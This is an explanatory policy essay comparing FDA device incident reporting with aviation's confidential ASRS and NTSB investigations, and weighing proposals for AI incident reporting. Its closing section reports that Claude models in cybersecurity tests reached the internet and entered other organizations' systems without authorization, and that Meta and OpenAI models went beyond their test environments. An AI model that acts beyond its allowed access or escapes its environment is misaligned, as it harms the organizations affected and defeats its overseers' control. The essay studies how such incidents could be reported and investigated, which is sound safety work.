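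Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their strokes. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

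Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase justifies an investigation, but wider use or more diligent reporting could also explain it. To find out whether the AI made surgery more dangerous, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each one, and a record of what the system displayed.

TruDi attracted an unusual amount of attention. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, and outsiders can't check its conclusion from the public reports alone.

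### Remedies and replies

The most modest remedy would be for the FDA to add fields for the model version, the type of patient and the part the AI played, and to reject reports that leave them blank. But this wouldn't help when nobody has the information. In one Dario report the user refused to help the company troubleshoot, and in another the user never replied.

Babic and colleagues also propose that manufacturers report every quarter if they have significantly updated a model's training data or the conditions of its use have changed substantially. These reports could include accuracy for different groups of patients and tests of whether similar patients get similar results. They would address drift more directly than any incident form, but manufacturers would be assessing their own products and couldn't report changes they hadn't noticed.

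Another option is a "nutrition label" for each model. It could list the kinds of patients the developer tested the model on, so that a clinic with very different patients would know to be careful. It might also prevent some user errors, but it couldn't show that the model's accuracy had fallen since the label was written.

Everhart and colleagues suggest enforcing the existing deadlines and publicly naming manufacturers that file many reports late. They also favor active surveillance, as does an editorial published with their study, and would make it possible by adding device identifiers to insurance claims and health records. A hospital using the tool that gives 80% scores could compare each score with the patient's eventual diagnosis and would soon see the error.

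Active surveillance can also misjudge an AI system's accuracy. If a correct sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert can look like a false alarm. Some patients never get the test that would show whether a prediction was right. Even so, Britain has required manufacturers to track the safety and performance of devices in use since June 2025, according to MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025).

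The FDA uses MAUDE to spot possible hazards, not to measure rates, so reports can be useful even if they don't show how often a failure occurs. For example, Babic and colleagues' sample included two useful reports that a patient-monitoring system had failed to send emergency alerts. This defense of MAUDE is weaker for late reports, which delay the warning, and for calibration errors, which may never lead to a warning.

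Companies and officials also defend the existing controls. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary's ultrasound software drew a complaint about mislabeled fetal body parts, told Reuters that the report did not indicate any safety issue. The US health department said the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as other products. Everhart, however, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach was "not up to the task". Reviewing incident data also requires staff, and former and current FDA scientists said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key unit left in early 2025.

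The FDA may still change its approach. AI is among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), though that guidance might not change incident reporting.

### Which faults would carry over to general-purpose AI

Some of MAUDE's faults are specific to medical device reporting. Because the FDA regulates the whole device, reports about broken scanners and expired test strips crowd out reports about algorithms. An AI reporting system would not have to use categories designed for hardware, and it could start without the FDA's exemptions that let manufacturers file summaries instead of individual reports.

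AI incident reports would probably be late too, since developers would face the same temptation to wait until they had decided what to do about a problem. It would probably also be hard to tell a model's error from a user's. If a programmer approves an AI agent's faulty command and it deletes a company's files, the report could attribute the loss to the programmer or the agent, much as HeartFlow's could attribute an error to the analyst or the software. A report would need to include the model version, the model's instructions and a log of its actions for anyone else to judge.

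Individual reports of AI incidents would also miss failures that appear only in aggregate. A job applicant can't tell from one rejection whether a hiring model marks down older people, but an employer with the results for thousands of applicants can. Developers of general-purpose models have one advantage over the FDA, because their logs can show how often people use a model. But they are often less able to find out what happened afterward. A hospital may eventually learn whether a patient had sepsis, while a chatbot's developer may never learn whether someone followed the chatbot's medical advice.

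## The case for confidential reports and independent investigation

Proposals for voluntary AI incident reporting use aviation as a model more often than the FDA's system, according to Wei and Heim. In US aviation, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to an agency that has no power to punish pilots. A body that neither builds aircraft nor regulates airlines investigates crashes. With medical devices, the manufacturer usually investigates the event, writes the report and sends it to its own regulator.

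### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA began inviting confidential safety reports in April 1975. A 1974 airline crash had exposed how little safety information people in aviation were sharing, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA soon handed the work to NASA because it thought people would report more freely to an agency that doesn't regulate them. NASA designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and still runs it.

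The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers can all report, and so can anyone else. Suppose that on March 2 a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 1,000 feet too high and passes close to another plane. A report would go through these steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a NASA form, which has a detachable strip for the pilot's name and contact details.
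2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard. NASA employs retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots for this work.
3. The staff can contact the pilot if anything is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
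5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly warns the FAA and others who need to know. It also publishes periodic findings for the public and the aviation industry.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. As of 2021, the FAA said that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

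The FAA might still learn of the altitude error from another source, such as a controller. It could then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it would not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
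- the pilot sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it (by March 12 if the pilot realized at once)

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and AOPA notes that they often file to get it. But NASA does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, and it forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

### How aviation handles accidents

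ASRS is only one part of aviation's reporting system. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper. One of them, the Aviation Safety Action Program, depends on partnerships with labor unions. Airlines must also report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and filing with ASRS does not replace a required report. Aviation therefore also combines voluntary and mandatory reporting, and an AI policy that copied only ASRS would leave out the mandatory part.

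The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses flight recorders and other evidence to find the causes of accidents, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim argue that companies cooperate partly because they want access to the findings. The NTSB then recommends changes, which regulators, lawmakers and companies can adopt or reject.

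| System | Who usually describes the event | What it mainly covers | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | The manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | The FDA regulates them |
| ASRS | Someone who was there | Mistakes, hazards, near misses | NASA does not regulate aviation |
| NTSB investigations | Independent investigators | Accidents | The NTSB can only recommend changes |

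### What near misses can teach

Supporters of the aviation model value near misses because each one is a chance to fix a fault before it hurts someone, and because near misses far outnumber accidents. Estimates of the ratio vary widely. In the hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, which is nearly five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate by Shojania and colleagues of up to 300 near misses per harmful event.

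The number of near misses that precede an accident matters a great deal if most people don't report them. Suppose staff report one near miss in 20, and each decision to report is independent. If five near misses come before an accident, the chance that someone reports at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If there are 300, the chance is almost 100%.

The hospital figure may be too low, because the study counted only reported incidents and people have less reason to report an event that hurt nobody. Neither figure is about AI, and nobody has shown that AI incidents have a similar ratio.

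Near misses also have to share causes with the accidents people want to prevent. Wei and Heim cite research finding that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events too. A shared cause seems plausible when an AI agent deletes the wrong files in a test, since it might do the same to a customer's files. A chatbot's everyday factual errors are less likely to reveal much about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

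The FDA's system captures fewer near misses because a manufacturer has to report a harmless malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A pilot who reports to ASRS doesn't have to make that prediction. The pilot can also explain why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time, which a manufacturer may never find out.

Wei and Heim cite research showing that ASRS has uncovered hazards that other sources missed. They say it had received more than two million reports by 2023. The FDA now receives about that many device reports in a single year, so the reputation of ASRS is not due to volume.

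In the slides *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel, who heads safety data management at the EU's aviation safety agency, calls incident reporting "enormously effective" and credits it with part of the fall in aviation deaths since the 1970s. Powel doesn't say how large a part, and is describing all incident reporting, not just confidential reports. Powel also calls it "resource hungry" and says that consistency is hard to achieve at scale.

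Like MAUDE, ASRS can't show how often something goes wrong, and an AI version would still miss failures that are visible only across many cases.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compare systems by seven choices that a designer has to make:

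- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who files reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it covers hazards, near misses or actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

Wei and Heim argue that the choice of aim affects most of the other choices. A government that wants to learn about mistakes should make people feel safe admitting them, while one that wants to punish careless companies needs names, evidence and the power to impose penalties. If one system tries to do both, the threat of a fine may discourage the reports the government could learn the most from. In one survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain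 the reports.

Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets the public prompt regulators to audit a company. The EU seems to be combining the two aims. Its draft guidance on serious AI incidents lists both early warning and provider accountability as purposes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

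The conflict may not be as sharp as Wei and Heim suggest. Pilots report to ASRS partly because the FAA has the power to punish them and agrees not to use it. Accountability can also make companies safer. Wei and Heim suggest that the data-breach laws Kesari studied may have worked by deterring careless practices, which a confidential system would probably not do.

The FDA offers companies much weaker protection than ASRS offers pilots, since a manufacturer's report goes to the regulator and then to the public.

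### Whether AI could copy ASRS

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS for US railroads, with poor results. It set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System and asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined (2.9%), and Wei and Heim note that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The 23 may employ more than 2.9% of rail workers, since railroads vary greatly in size, but NASA's involvement was not enough to persuade most companies to join. Pilots can use ASRS without their airline's approval, so an AI version might do better if it didn't depend on companies signing up.

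Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would embrace such a system. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others might need to learn from an incident. AI companies have almost no unions to help run a program. A general-purpose model can cause harm in banks, schools and hospitals, whereas aviation incidents happen within one industry. Wei and Heim also worry that a relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

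Copying the waiver poses another difficulty. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their certificates, but AI engineers don't need a government license to work. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employers. A promise from a regulator would not help with that, but whistleblower protection might.

### Proposals for AI

Shrishak (2023) argues in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* that developers and users of AI should report near misses and learn how people prevented serious incidents. Existing lists of AI incidents rely mainly on media reports, which usually appear after the harm. News organizations have little reason to cover an accident that didn't happen, even if they hear about it.

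*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, offers a more detailed plan. It proposes that Congress create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report harms, hazards and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. They could keep their identities hidden from everyone except the hub's staff, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation.

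Companies that shared their incidents could get earlier or fuller access to other reports, which might appeal to a developer that wants to know what has gone wrong at its competitors. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

The hub would offer weaker protection than ASRS in one important way, because its staff might pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say the government should take steps to minimize retribution against companies that come forward, but they don't propose a ban on using the reports for enforcement, so a company's lawyers would probably still see reporting as a legal risk.

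Dixon and Frase draw on the NTSB instead. Their proposed agency would investigate the causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety rules. Developers would have to build systems that record the information investigators need. They also want the agency to hold AI companies accountable, which could make it harder for the agency to get the cooperation the NTSB receives.

### Anthropic's disclosures as a test

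In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Anthropic investigated its own cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it reported that the models were in cybersecurity tests and had been told their environment was a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned and found no attempt at concealment.

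Confidential reporting would have been most useful before the models entered anyone's systems. An engineer who spotted an unintended internet connection could have reported it as a near miss, and a hub could then have warned all developers, without naming the engineer's company, to check their test environments. The incidents at Meta and OpenAI suggest that other companies needed such a warning. Whether the warning would have reached them in time depends on when someone first noticed the problem.

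Once a model had entered a real organization's systems, the event was no longer a near miss. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with names attached, and a close copy of ASRS might do the same with reports of unauthorized computer access. Anthropic's staff could then have lost the protection meant to encourage them to report.

The case for independent investigation is stronger. Anthropic reached an unflattering conclusion about its own models, which makes its account more credible. But it decided what to examine and what to publish, and outsiders would need to see the records to confirm that the models hid nothing. An agency like the NTSB could check those records, interview staff and look for a common cause across the incidents at all three companies. It would need legal power to obtain the evidence, because most of it would be on the companies' computers.

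### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight for the most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks those controls
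- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else

None of the four includes reporting incidents to the government. If Anthropic's incidents happened again, the board committee should hear about them, but the accord would not require the company to tell a public agency. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

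The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Unlike NTSB investigators, who try to explain a particular accident and don't work for the airline, these auditors will assess whether controls work at the company that hires them.

Separately, the government's new AI task force told the companies in October to report incidents, as Stan (2026) described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, so a company that kept an incident to itself would not breach any duty under it.
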